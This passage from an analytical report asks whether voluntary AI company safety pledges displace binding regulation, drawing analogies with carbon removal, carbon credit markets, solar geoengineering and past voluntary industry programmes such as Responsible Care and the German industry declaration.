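Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that their results may not apply to decision-makers, but add that politicians in many countries answer to the public, so a public that still wants emissions cuts could hold them accountable for making those cuts. Voters can do this only if they notice what their government is doing, and a ministry can rely on removals in 2050 in a table of projections that hardly anyone reads.

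Surveys of attitudes would not detect deterrence that works through prices, as with the steelmaker that buys cheap permits. The experiments also don't resemble a political campaign. Antoan and colleagues' participants saw a short text and a picture, whereas an industry can spend years promoting a technology to the same few officials. Merk and Wagner suggest that crowding out may depend more on policymakers' perceptions and on vested interests than on anything their experiments measured.

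None of this shows that decision-makers are more prone to deterrence. In a 2019 survey that Merk and Wagner cite, laypeople cut back on mitigation in response to climate engineering, but experts on the subject did not. The null results also count against one version of the argument, in which the public hears of a remedy, worries less and stops demanding emissions cuts. That version most resembles the criticism that AI pledges make people feel safer than they are.

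### Companies that buy carbon credits

A company that buys a carbon credit pays for a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has removed from the air or avoided emitting. Most credits are for avoided emissions, from projects such as protecting a forest or capturing methane from a landfill, so they are imperfect evidence about carbon removal. But researchers can use the credit market to study how thousands of companies choose between cutting their own emissions and buying credits.

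Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026), in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*, begin with a model of that choice. A company has promised to bring its net emissions down to a certain level and wants to do so as cheaply as possible. It chooses an amount of its own cuts, *a*, such that

C′(a) = (η/γ) × p

Here C′(a) is the cost of a little more effort on cuts, η is the number of tonnes that effort saves, p is the price of a credit, and γ is the fraction of a tonne that each credit counts for in the company's claims. If a credit counts for a full tonne, the company makes every cut that costs less per tonne than a credit and buys credits for the rest. Suppose it has promised to reduce net emissions by 100 tonnes, credits cost $10, and it can cut only 30 tonnes for less than $10 a tonne. It will cut 30 tonnes and buy 70 credits. If credits cost less, it would cut less.

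In the model, the company cuts its emissions less because credits are cheaper, even if every credit is genuine. Panizza and colleagues call this moral licensing, but that term means feeling entitled to do harm after doing some good, and the model doesn't include feelings. The price effect is a convincing mechanism for deterrence, but it does not support premise 2.

The researchers tested the model by studying how companies responded when journalists at the *Guardian*, *Die Zeit* and SourceMaterial reported in January 2023 that most rainforest credits issued under the leading methods did not represent real emission reductions. Credit prices fell, and some companies stopped buying. The researchers compared these companies with others that kept buying, before and after the news. The companies that stopped buying cut their direct emissions per unit of revenue by about 12.7% more. When the researchers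 subtracted every credit from its buyer's emissions, as if each were worth a full tonne, a gap of 7.4% remained, though this result was less statistically certain.

The scandal affected the whole market, but each company decided for itself whether to stop buying credits. Panizza and colleagues give the example of EasyJet, which announced in late 2022, before the January reports, that it would stop relying on offsets and put the money into newer aircraft, more efficient operations and cleaner fuel. An airline with those plans might have cut its emissions faster than its rivals whatever happened to the credit market. Companies that reduced their purchases by at least 70% without stopping showed no clear improvement over the rest, which is odd if credits were holding back cuts. The study also found no clear difference in total emissions per unit of revenue, which include emissions from purchased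 energy and supply chains. The study makes it more plausible that credits deter emissions cuts, but the 12.7% is probably not a good measure of the size of that effect.

Kim, Li and Wu (2024), in *Carbon Offsets*, studied how companies responded when a rating agency changed how it scored them on environmental and social issues, lowering some companies' ratings. Among those companies, low emitters bought more cheap, low-quality credits, while heavy emitters cut more of their own emissions. Credits seem to have substituted for cuts at the low emitters, but these companies had the least to cut, which suggests that the overall damage was limited.

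Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, examined environmental data and more than 400 sustainability reports from 89 multinational companies. They found no significant difference between the climate strategies of companies that bought credits and those that did not. The companies in the sample accounted for a quarter of all credits used in 2022, yet even the five largest buyers spent an average of only about 1% as much on offsetting as on capital investment. Many companies also pass the cost of credits on to customers, Stolz and Probst note. Buying credits can therefore hardly have left these companies short of money for emissions cuts. Credits could still deter cuts, however, because in the model of Panizza and colleagues the cheapest credits deter the most.

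Some in the industry claim that companies that buy carbon credits cut their emissions faster. *Offsets discredited. Again*, by REDD-Monitor, traces this claim to reports by Ecosystem Marketplace in 2023 and MSCI Carbon Markets in 2024, and describes a later briefing in which the research groups SOMO and Data Desk call the link "statistically flawed". A simple correlation would be hard to interpret anyway. Kim and colleagues found that larger companies and those with net-zero commitments are more likely to use offsets, and such companies may also be more likely to cut emissions for other reasons. Carbon News also raises the possibility that a company's progress on emissions determines how many credits it buys, rather than the reverse, and adds that company data are too inconsistent to follow this over many years.

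### Governments and industries that plan on removal

Research on governments consists mostly of case studies. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces a collection of them, all from Europe.

Hougaard's study covers Denmark, where biochar has a surprisingly large role in climate policy. Biochar is a kind of charcoal made by heating plant material with little oxygen, and it stores carbon when farmers mix it into soil. By counting on it, Denmark can keep its intensive livestock farming much as it is. But producers would have to increase output enormously to meet the plan, and if they fail, emissions will be higher than the country planned.

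Palm and colleagues found something similar in the petrochemical industry. Petrochemical companies describe carbon dioxide captured from the air as a future replacement for oil as a raw material for plastic. This lets them present plastic production as part of a circular economy without having to explain how they will use less oil. Their plans include little about making less plastic.

In Switzerland, von Rothkirch and colleagues looked at "residual" emissions, the ones so hard to eliminate that a country expects to compensate for them with removal. People involved in Swiss policy interpret the term flexibly, but policymakers rarely discuss this. The definition matters because an industry has less reason to cut emissions that count as residual. *Beyond 'doing both'* quotes a 2022 statement by the country's environment office that removal is no panacea and that avoiding emissions remains central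 to its policy. Even if the office means this, the government could still count too many emissions as residual.

The European Union is the most concrete case. Brad and Schneider describe how agribusiness and biomass companies lobbied for "carbon farming", in which farmers earn money by storing carbon in soil and plants. They argue that the resulting EU targets do not fully separate removals from emissions cuts. Under one regulation, governments can use some of the carbon that land and forests absorb to cover emissions from transport and other sectors, and so meet their legal targets with fewer cuts in those sectors.

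In the same collection, Stanley found that measuring forests more accurately produced more carbon credits without storing any more carbon. If companies use the extra credits to justify their emissions, better measurement makes the problem worse. Price and colleagues found that Britain still lacked the standards needed for a large market in biochar credits. They worry that the expectation of cheap credits could weaken efforts to cut emissions even before such a market exists.

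These studies show clearly who gains from removal and how it enters a plan, but not what would have happened without it. Danish governments might have spared livestock farming anyway and justified it some other way, such as by citing jobs or exports, in which case biochar had no effect on emissions. Markusson and colleagues conclude that promoting removal reduces the pressure for emissions cuts "or introduces risks of this happening", which are two very different findings. They also argue that deterrence is structural and that researchers cannot easily isolate it as a single piece of evidence. They may be right, but nobody can say how large the effect is without isolating it. And because the collection set out to explore how deterrence works, it isn't a representative sample of the countries planning to use removal.

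The EU rule offers the best chance of measuring this effect. A researcher could count the tonnes of transport emissions that each government covers with carbon absorbed by land. The total would be only an upper limit on the emissions cuts displaced, because without the rule some governments would have missed their targets or negotiated weaker ones.

Researchers could also look for the effect by comparing countries that plan on removal with countries that do not, but few countries remain in the second group. By February 2024, net-zero pledges covered nearly 90% of national emissions, and a net-zero target allows some removal by definition. *Beyond 'doing both'* also notes that people now rarely call openly for removal to make up for slow emissions cuts. Deterrence may have declined, or it may just have become harder to find in official documents.

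Premise 1 is stronger for carbon removal than for solar geoengineering, but only in a modest form. Removal has given some European governments and industries a way to avoid cutting certain emissions, and some companies would probably cut more if they couldn't buy credits. Nobody has shown how much higher emissions are as a result. Premise 2 is weaker still, because the most convincing explanations of how emissions cuts are deterred involve prices, accounting rules and lobbying, none of which depends on people feeling safer. Of the three, lobbying is the most obviously available to AI companies.

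## How a substitute rule differs from a substitute technology

Carbon removal can displace emissions cuts because prices and accounting rules treat a tonne of carbon dioxide taken out of the air as equal to a tonne never emitted. AI law has no common unit for equating a pledge with a legal requirement, which is a reason to doubt premise 3, the analogy between pledges and the two climate technologies.

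The table compares the three substitutes on six points. "The original" means emissions cuts in the two climate columns and binding regulation in the last one.

| | Carbon removal | Solar geoengineering | AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Carbon dioxide already in the air | Warming | The company's conduct |
| Unit shared with the original | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | None in national emissions accounts | None |
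| Likely supplier | A forest owner or removal company, sometimes the polluter | A government | The company that a law would regulate |
| Typical failure | It stores less than planned | Someone stops it | The company weakens or breaks it |
| Would complete success make the original unnecessary? | For the climate, yes | No | For most of the conduct, yes |
| Can it turn into the original? | No | No | Yes, if a legislature enacts it |

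### Conduct, units and suppliers

A power station that pays for carbon removal still burns coal, and solar geoengineering would not reduce emissions. But an AI company that keeps a promise to let outsiders test its models changes its own conduct in roughly the way a testing law would have required.

The likeness between a pledge and a law makes displacement more likely. A minister who has to explain why the country has no testing law can say that the companies already test, and many listeners will accept that. A minister who planned to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight could not say that emissions had fallen. Carbon removal is more like a pledge than reflecting sunlight is, because it acts on the same gas as emissions cuts. The likeness also makes displacement less harmful, as long as the companies keep their word.

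In *Overshoot and Recover?*, an article on the ethics of carbon removal, Bourban follows the IPCC in counting removal as a kind of mitigation. He still wants to distinguish removal from emissions cuts, because they differ in effect and one can crowd out the other. The same could be true of pledges and statutes, so a defender of pledges would not settle much by arguing that a pledge is a kind of regulation and therefore cannot displace regulation.

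In carbon accounts, a government can subtract 10 million tonnes of removal from 10 million tonnes of emissions and report zero. But even if no stored carbon escapes, an emission raises the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by more than an equal removal lowers it, as Bourban notes. The gap widens as the amounts grow. *Beyond ‘doing both’* warns that treating the two as equal makes governments more likely to rely too much on removal.

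Pledges and laws have no common unit of measurement. A market cannot price a trade between a promise to share information and a power to impose fines, and an economic model cannot substitute one for the other. Displacement is therefore less likely, because it cannot happen routinely as it does with carbon credits. In this respect, AI pledges are more like solar geoengineering than carbon removal, since a government cannot count reflected sunlight in its emissions accounts.

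But measuring removals and emissions cuts in the same unit also limits the damage. A country that plans to remove 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide can formally replace at most 100 million tonnes of cuts with that plan. Pledges and laws share no such unit, so a legislature can give up an entire statute, including its inspectors and penalties, for a promise to publish a document, and nobody can use figures to prove that the trade was bad. Pledges may displace law less often than removal displaces emissions cuts, but when they do, the public could lose much more than it gains.

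The companies that sell carbon removal are often not the ones that have to cut emissions, and the two groups can want different rules. When planning the EU's 2040 climate target, the European Commission asked whether to set one net target or separate targets for cuts and removals, which would prevent one from replacing the other. According to the Green European Journal's *The EU's 2040 Climate Target*, only 21.2% of respondents wanted the single net target. Businesses made up 81.2% of that group, led by fossil fuel companies, energy-intensive industries and the chemical sector. Developers of carbon removal wanted separate targets, because a removal target would help create a market for them.

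An AI pledge has no independent seller. The company that would bear the cost of a law helps write the pledge and can offer it the week a bill comes up for a vote. This makes displacement more likely than in either climate case. The closest match is a polluter that supplies its own carbon removal, such as a livestock business that stores carbon in its soil while keeping its cattle.

An outside body could loosen the companies' control. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The law requires most brokers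 to belong to it. If AI companies could leave their standards body whenever they liked, they would still be supplying the substitute for law themselves.

### Failure, success and conversion into law

A planted forest can burn even if its owner meant to protect it. Similarly, a pledge can fail when a company runs the tests it promised and they miss a danger. But a company can also abandon its pledge. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Solar geoengineering is a closer match than carbon removal, because a government could also decide to stop it, and the warming it had held back would then follow.

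A company will offer a pledge more readily if it can withdraw it, but the pledge may not displace law for as long. If carbon removals planned for 2080 fail, nobody can show it until late in the century, when the carbon dioxide is already in the air. A broken pledge can come to light within months, while the legislature can still return to the bill it dropped. But somebody has to notice first, which is harder when companies back away from their pledges quietly.

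If carbon removal worked perfectly, at any scale and at low cost, it could stop global warming without emissions cuts. There would still be other reasons to cut emissions. Bourban, for example, cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels cause more than 10 million premature deaths a year. Solar geoengineering could not replace cuts even in theory, because the carbon dioxide left in the air would keep making the oceans more acidic. Pledges are more like carbon removal. If all companies kept all their promises, they would already be doing most of what a law would require. This would give the law's opponents an excellent argument, which makes displacement more likely.

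The last point makes displacement less likely. A legislature can turn a pledge to run outside tests into a legal duty by copying the text and adding a penalty, as some have already done with parts of AI companies' safety frameworks, whereas planting trees never turns into closing a coal mine. The pledge may also make the law easier to pass. Companies that already pay for tests lose little when a law requires them, and they gain if it makes their rivals pay too. Officials can learn from the pledge what testing costs and what it finds. The danger is that legislators will copy the pledge and add no other duties, so that the law passes on time but requires less than it otherwise would have.

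Of these six points, the lack of a unit matters a great deal because it rules out the mechanism with the best climate evidence behind it. Pledges can also help regulation by being converted into law, whereas carbon removal has no similar way to help emissions cuts. Displacement could still happen because the regulated company supplies the pledge, and can offer it in exchange for the withdrawal of a bill that would regulate it. Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general statement, since a pledge resembles carbon removal on some points, solar geoengineering on others, and neither on its supplier or its conversion into law. A narrower version, that pledges displace law through political bargains, is still plausible.

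### The three types of deterrence in one AI bill

McLaren's three types of mitigation deterrence can help show the harm such a bargain might do. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require outside safety tests for every new frontier model, and the companies expect to release 20 models over the next two years. With neither the bill nor a pledge, they would have 8 of the models tested, and the bill would raise that to 20. The companies offer to have all 20 tested voluntarily, the legislature drops the bill, and they then have only 12 tested.

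**Substitution and failure.** If the bill was certain to pass, the bargain left 8 models untested that the law would have covered. If it might have failed anyway, the loss is smaller. Call the bill's chance of passing *p*. Without the pledge, the expected number of tested models is

20*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 12*p*

If the bill had an even chance of passing, this comes to 14, so the bargain led to 2 fewer tests than we would expect without it. If the chance was one in four, it comes to 11, so the broken pledge led to 1 more test. At a one-in-three chance, the two are equal. A broken pledge therefore does not by itself show that the pledge did harm. We also need to know how likely the law was, and how many models the companies would have tested with neither a pledge nor a law.

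A pledge can cause a rebound by increasing demand for AI. Suppose some hospitals had been putting off buying AI systems and now buy them because they trust the pledge. Other customers do the same, and the companies meet the demand by releasing 30 models instead of 20. If they still test 60% of them, the number of untested models rises from 8 to 12. In the climate case, captured carbon dioxide can similarly help an oil company pump more oil. Rebounds can occur even if companies keep the pledge, since fully tested models can still have faults that the tests missed. A law could also create misplaced trust, so only the trust beyond what a law would have created counts against the pledge.

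**Imagined offsets.** Parties other than the legislature may also rely on the promise. For example, a foreign government might decide not to set up its own testing institute, and the hospitals might skip a trial they would have run on their own patient records. The promise would then have replaced the institute and the trial as well as the law.

In McLaren's tree-planting example, four parties claimed the same 100 tonnes, and at most one could be right. Information isn't used up when one party relies on it, so if the companies test a model well and publish the results, the legislature, the foreign government and the hospitals can all use them. Relying on the same promise does harm when the parties need different things, for example if the tests covered hacking but the hospitals needed to know about medical errors. It also does harm if each party assumes another is checking whether the tests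 took place.

Some AI companies have made pledges in more than one country. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles after a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which had all signed the White House accord in September 2026. Duball reports that American officials are sticking with self-regulation after that accord. They might have done so without it, and there is no evidence that the British government gave up any measure because of the new principles.

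### Three hard cases

An airline's net-zero pledge, like an AI pledge, is a promise about the company's own conduct, but the airline may plan to keep it partly by buying carbon credits. The pledge can then fail because the airline abandons it or because the credits are worthless. Offset markets and net-zero pledges are ways of governing companies, but they depend on a technology or on someone else's project, so the climate side of the comparison includes substitute rules as well as substitute technologies. The evidence on credit markets applies directly to pledges that rely on credits. Those pledges have a common unit and an outside supplier, and most AI pledges have neither.

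The EU's 2040 target shows that a substitute can also operate inside a binding law. The law requires net emissions 90% below their 1990 level. From 2036, up to 5 percentage points of that cut can come from international carbon credits, 2 more than the Commission proposed, according to the European Parliament's *EU climate law*. At least 85 points must therefore be achieved at home. Past crediting schemes delivered less than a fifth of the reductions they promised, according to the Green European Journal. If the new credits did no better, 5 points of credits would deliver less than 1 point of real reductions, and the total cut would be less than 86%. The law calls for high-quality credits, so they may do better.

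Industry has also won concessions in the EU's carbon market, where companies need permits to emit. Reforms described in CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) would let companies use international credits from 2036 and keep free permits for longer. Legislators could create a similar weakness in AI law by accepting membership of an industry scheme as proof of compliance. The scheme would then displace part of a law that had already passed.

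A pledge can also depend on technology that does not exist yet. Stan reports that the signatories of the September accord have agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place a month later. If a roadmap relies on methods nobody has yet made to work, it is very similar to a climate plan that relies on carbon removal. A government that permits a risky release now because better controls should exist in two years is making the same kind of bet as one that permits emissions now because of removals planned for 2080.

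Bourban describes three conditions that make this kind of substitution more likely: people want to avoid an uncomfortable change, they have a general faith in technical solutions, and influential scenarios include large amounts of carbon removal. The first two could easily apply to AI. The third has no obvious equivalent, because AI policy has no counterpart to the IPCC scenarios that quantify the future remedy.

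A roadmap can also be part of the solution. *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce, 2023) recommends that anyone who refers to future negative emissions be asked for a detailed roadmap showing that those emissions are feasible. For AI, a published roadmap would let outsiders judge how much a company is relying on controls it does not have. It would need to explain what the company will do if a control is late. For that purpose, the Seoul signatories' promise not to deploy a model in the extreme case is more useful than a target date. A law could not force anyone to invent a safeguard, but it could prohibit release until one existed.

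Finally, even if every existing developer keeps its promises, those promises do not bind newcomers, as a law would. President Trump published the September agreement as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Only its six signatories have promised anything under it. A company founded next year could skip the tests and release its models sooner, which would give the six a reason to skip theirs.

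Enforcement would also matter. Penalties are most useful when a company runs short of money or a rival is about to overtake it, because breaking the promise may then be worth more than keeping it. Pledges lack public authority too, since even companies that keep their Seoul promises perfectly choose their own risk thresholds. A legislature could set stricter ones and let inspectors demand documents, and voters who disagreed could remove the politicians responsible.

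In this case a pledge that displaced a law would do little harm at first, but possibly a lot later. Turning the pledge into law would also demand little of the companies, because they would already be doing what the law required. A company that opposed such a law might want to keep the option of stopping, or it might reasonably fear that the law would require a testing method that soon goes out of date.

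### Separate targets and their nearest counterpart

Many climate analysts want to prevent deterrence by setting separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and wants to reach net emissions of 10 million. Under a single net target, it could emit 30 million and remove 20 million. Separate targets might require it to emit no more than 15 million and remove at least 5 million. If removal then fails completely, the country adds 30 million tonnes a year to the air under the single target and 15 million under separate targets. NewClimate Institute's *Options for supporting carbon dioxide removal* argues that leaks from storage also matter less under separate targets, because the emissions cut is already secure.

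The World Resources Institute recommends separate targets for removal and emissions cuts, partly because some oil and gas companies and countries treat removal as a way to delay moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, wants the EU to adopt a separate target for permanent removal. Höglund and colleagues would set interim targets for both removal and emissions cuts and add a "like-for-like" rule, under which only permanent storage could cancel out fossil fuel emissions. A company could not then offset today's oil emissions with carbon stored in a forest that may burn in thirty years.

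Separate targets also appear to be practical. IEA-ETSAP's *Europe 2025* describes a study that modelled the European energy system with one target for emissions cuts, another for temporary removals and a third for permanent removals. The researchers found this feasible and said it could give clearer signals than a single net target.

The EU chose the single target anyway. Carbon Gap's *No targets, no clarity* (2025) criticized the Commission's proposal for not specifying how much of the 90% should come from emissions cuts, permanent removals and land. The Green European Journal attributes the choice to a push for simpler rules, concern about industrial competitiveness, and a wish to keep political support for an ambitious headline figure by giving governments flexibility. The journal supports separate targets but concedes that they would not fully solve the problem, because deterrence is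 rooted in economies' dependence on fossil fuels.

Separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal depend on measuring both in tonnes. In the example, officials can add 85 million tonnes of cuts to 5 million tonnes of removal and confirm that the country reaches its goal. An auditor can also catch a company that moves tonnes from one account to the other. A government could not require three-fifths of AI safety to come from law and two-fifths from pledges, because nobody could measure either share.

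The nearest counterpart for pledges would be to give legislation its own tasks and dates. A government could list what only a law can provide, such as penalties, duties on companies that have not signed and the right to demand documents, and declare that no pledge counts as progress on that list. When it accepted a pledge, it could also set a date for a vote on the bill and keep that date however well the companies behaved. The 2023 White House pledge was meant to last until regulation came into force, but it set no deadline for Congress to decide.

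This remedy could reduce testing. In the earlier example, the companies offered to test all 20 models because the legislature would drop the bill in return. If the vote goes ahead anyway, they may offer nothing, and if the bill then fails, they test 8 models instead of 12. The timetable is also weaker than an emissions target, because legislators can meet it by voting the bill down.

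## When voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law

Companies offered promises in place of laws long before AI. Chemical makers, food companies and heavy energy users have adopted voluntary programmes while governments were considering rules for them, and economists and political scientists have studied whether the rules then became less likely. This research compares one way of governing companies with another, so it is a closer guide to AI pledges than the research on carbon removal.

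The law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita have the same worry about corporate pledges to look after workers, customers and communities. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark choices for corporate reform*, quotes their argument that these pledges are counterproductive because they deflect outside pressure for government measures. The argument holds only if people who want a law respond to a pledge by asking for less, and if they had some chance of getting the law to begin with.

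### Why campaigners might settle for a pledge

Campaigning for a law is expensive because supporters have to organise, hire experts and keep legislators interested for years. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can take advantage of this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. This restraint can deter campaigners by making them better off, whereas a company ordinarily keeps a rival out of a market by making the rival's prospects worse, for instance by building a bigger factory than it needs.

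A simplified rule captures the idea. Campaigners seek a law if

p × (benefit of law − benefit of pledge) > cost of campaign

where p is the chance that the campaign succeeds. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the campaigners, a pledge would be worth 50, and a campaign costs 30 and has an even chance of success. Without a pledge, campaigning is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. That is more than 30, so they campaign. Once the companies have made the pledge, a law would add only another 50, and campaigning is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The campaigners go home.

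The companies could have offered less. Any pledge worth more than 40 would have stopped the campaign, because 0.5 × (100 − 40) is 30.

If the campaign has only a 5% chance of success, it is worth 5 on average and costs 30, so nobody campaigns even without a pledge. The pledge then displaces nothing, and whatever it delivers is a gain. With these benefits and costs, a pledge worth 50 changes whether people campaign only when the chance of success is between 30% and 60%. Below 30%, they would not campaign even without the pledge, and above 60%, they campaign despite it.

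Displacement can leave campaigners better off. In the even-chance example, accepting the pledge gives them 50 for certain, while a campaign would have given them 50 on average and cost them 30. The rest of the public doesn't pay for the campaign, so it saves nothing when the campaigners accept a pledge instead. If the public values the law and the pledge as much as the campaigners do, then on average a pledge worth 50 leaves it as well off as a campaign would have, and a pledge worth 41 leaves it slightly worse off.

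The harm is much greater when people overrate the pledge. If it looks worth 50 but is really worth 10, the campaigners still give up their campaign, and the public gets 10 instead of an average of 50. McLaren similarly warned about overrating carbon removal.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was. They found that companies cut their releases when membership rose. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show whether the cuts then prevented one. A large conservation movement can also frighten a company in other ways, such as by organising a boycott.

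### Waiting for the companies to act

That rule treats a pledge as either stopping a law or not, whereas *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) focuses more on delay. In the simplest version of its model, one company faces one regulator. The regulator wants the company to change its conduct, but would rather the company did so voluntarily than pay to write rules and inspect. The company would prefer not to change, but if it must, it would rather avoid the red tape.

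These preferences produce a standoff. If the regulator expects the company to act soon, it waits. But if the regulator is going to wait, the company has no reason to act. The only stable outcome is one in which each side might move at any time and neither can predict when the other will. In their 2015 working paper, Egorov and Harstad calculate how often each should move:

rate of self-regulation = r × (s − q)/q

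rate of public regulation = r × c/k

Here r is the yearly discount rate, s is the regulator's yearly benefit from better conduct, and q is what the regulator would pay each year to enforce that conduct. The company's yearly cost of behaving better is c, and k is the extra yearly cost of doing so under official supervision.

Suppose r is 5%, s and c are both 100, and q and k are both 50. The company then regulates itself at a rate of 5% a year and the regulator steps in at a rate of 10% a year. On average, one of them acts after 1/0.15 years, or about six years and eight months, and two times out of three it is the regulator. If the company had no way to regulate itself, the regulator would have acted on the first day. The possibility of a voluntary measure therefore causes the whole delay, even when the company never adopts one. Under the definition of mitigation deterrence, the mere prospect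 of carbon removal can likewise count.

Results come faster when regulating costs less. If q falls from 50 to 20, the company's rate rises to 20% a year, the average wait falls to three years and four months, and only one case in three ends in public regulation. The threat of regulation is more believable, so the regulator needs to carry it out less often. For AI, this suggests that a government could shorten the wait by hiring people who know how to test models, even before it decides whether to pass a law.

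The regulator's presence also determines who gains from voluntary measures. When a regulator is ready to act, companies regulate themselves to prevent new rules, and being able to do so helps them and harms activists. The effect is reversed when no regulator is active and companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts.

In their model, Egorov and Harstad assume that a company can never undo its self-regulation. AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, so a sensible regulator should value their promises less than the model implies and be less willing to delay regulation while waiting for them. Officials who treat these promises as permanent would wait too long.

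### How voters, activists and officials respond

These models depend on people wanting a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by surveying three American groups that can demand environmental rules: voters, activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials. The questions covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers described a voluntary programme to some participants, varying its details, and described none to others. They asked both groups whether they supported government regulation.

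A programme's breadth is the share of the industry that joins, and its depth is how far it goes beyond existing law. Even programmes of relatively modest depth reduced support for regulation in all three groups, and the effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

Surprisingly, modest programmes worked even on activists, who presumably know a lot about how companies behave. The rule about campaign costs may explain this. Activists can run only a limited number of campaigns, so it is reasonable for them to drop an issue on which every company has already acted.

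Full participation may matter because a single holdout gives officials a reason to pass a law, which would bind the company that the programme doesn't. An industry that wants to avoid regulation should therefore work hardest to persuade the last few companies to join, and a company that refuses to sign might help those campaigning for a law.

The following figures are invented to show how a loss of support could affect a bill. Suppose the bill's political support is the average of support among activists, voters and officials, with each group weighted equally. Without a programme, 72% of activists, 50% of voters and 39% of officials favour regulation. If every company joins a programme, support falls by 20 points among activists and by 10 points each among voters and officials.

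| | No programme | Every company joins |
|---|---|---|
| Activists | 72% | 52% |
| Voters | 50% | 40% |
| Officials | 39% | 29% |
| Average with equal weights | 54% | 40% |

If a bill needs more than 50% on this measure, the programme defeats it. This result depends on the weights. If only officials mattered, the bill would have failed with or without a programme, and if only activists mattered, it would have survived either way. A programme is decisive when support is already close to what the bill needs. Similarly, in the rule about campaigners, the pledge mattered only when the chance of success was intermediate. Real legislatures don't average opinions like this, and a single committee chair can matter more than thousands of voters.

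Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation, whereas most of the geoengineering experiments showed no loss of support for emissions cuts. One likely reason is that reading about a technology that might cool the planet someday gives people no reason to think a particular tax is unnecessary. They have a much stronger reason to think a regulation is unnecessary when every company has joined a voluntary programme. The evidence from voluntary programmes therefore supports premise 2, that a promised remedy lowers the felt need for the costly one, better than the evidence from the climate technologies that inspired it.

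### When an easier policy is on the menu

A government can also weaken support for a strict policy by proposing a gentle one itself. Experiments published in 2019 measured support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option. When the nudge was also available, only 55% did, although participants could choose both.

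People gave up the tax only when the easier policy seemed to deal with the same problem. In a later experiment, the green nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%. To check whether people simply dislike choosing two policies at once, the researchers offered some participants a nudge about retirement savings instead, and about 44% supported the tax with or without it.

The effect also appeared among people trained in public policy. The researchers repeated the experiment with 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Of those who decided about the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who decided about the nudge first.

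The last experiment is the most useful for AI policy. Support for the tax was 60% when people considered the nudge first, but rose to 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce total emissions. Support for the nudge was 82% without the explanation and 79% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that officials could announce an AI pledge, say plainly what it leaves out, and lose little support for a law.

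A nudge is a government policy, though, and nobody in the experiments had a commercial interest in exaggerating what it could achieve. AI companies do have such an interest in their pledges, and they usually write the announcements themselves.

### Three programmes and the laws around them

Experiments measure what people say after reading a short description. The history of voluntary programmes involves actual laws, but each programme ran only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without it.

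**Responsible Care.** In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere expected strict new laws. The Canadian industry association launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme covered most of the large companies but had little enforcement. Researchers found that, over its early years, American members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members.

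Responsible Care had mixed results at best as a way of preventing law. Congress passed an act in 1986 that made companies report their toxic releases to the public, and it greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Those laws might have been stricter without Responsible Care, or they might have been the same. The case is better evidence that a broad programme can lack substance than that it can prevent legislation.

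**The German industry declaration.** In March 1995, German industry associations promised to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005, compared with 1987. In return, the government shelved a planned regulation on waste heat and refrained from imposing an energy tax on industry. This is the clearest of the three cases because the two sides made the exchange openly. It resembles the bargain in which AI companies offer tests and a legislature drops its bill.

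A new coalition government introduced an energy tax in 1999 anyway, with reduced rates for industry. If the declaration did hold back the tax, it delayed it by about four years and perhaps helped industry get some of the reduced rates. But by 1995 European governments had failed for years to agree on a common energy tax, and many German politicians feared that acting alone would drive factories abroad. The government may have already decided against the tax, and the declaration may have given it a respectable reason for that decision.

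The US Environmental Protection Agency started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases reached the 50% goal a year early, but a large part of the fall came before the programme began, and rules to protect the ozone layer were already phasing out some of the chemicals.

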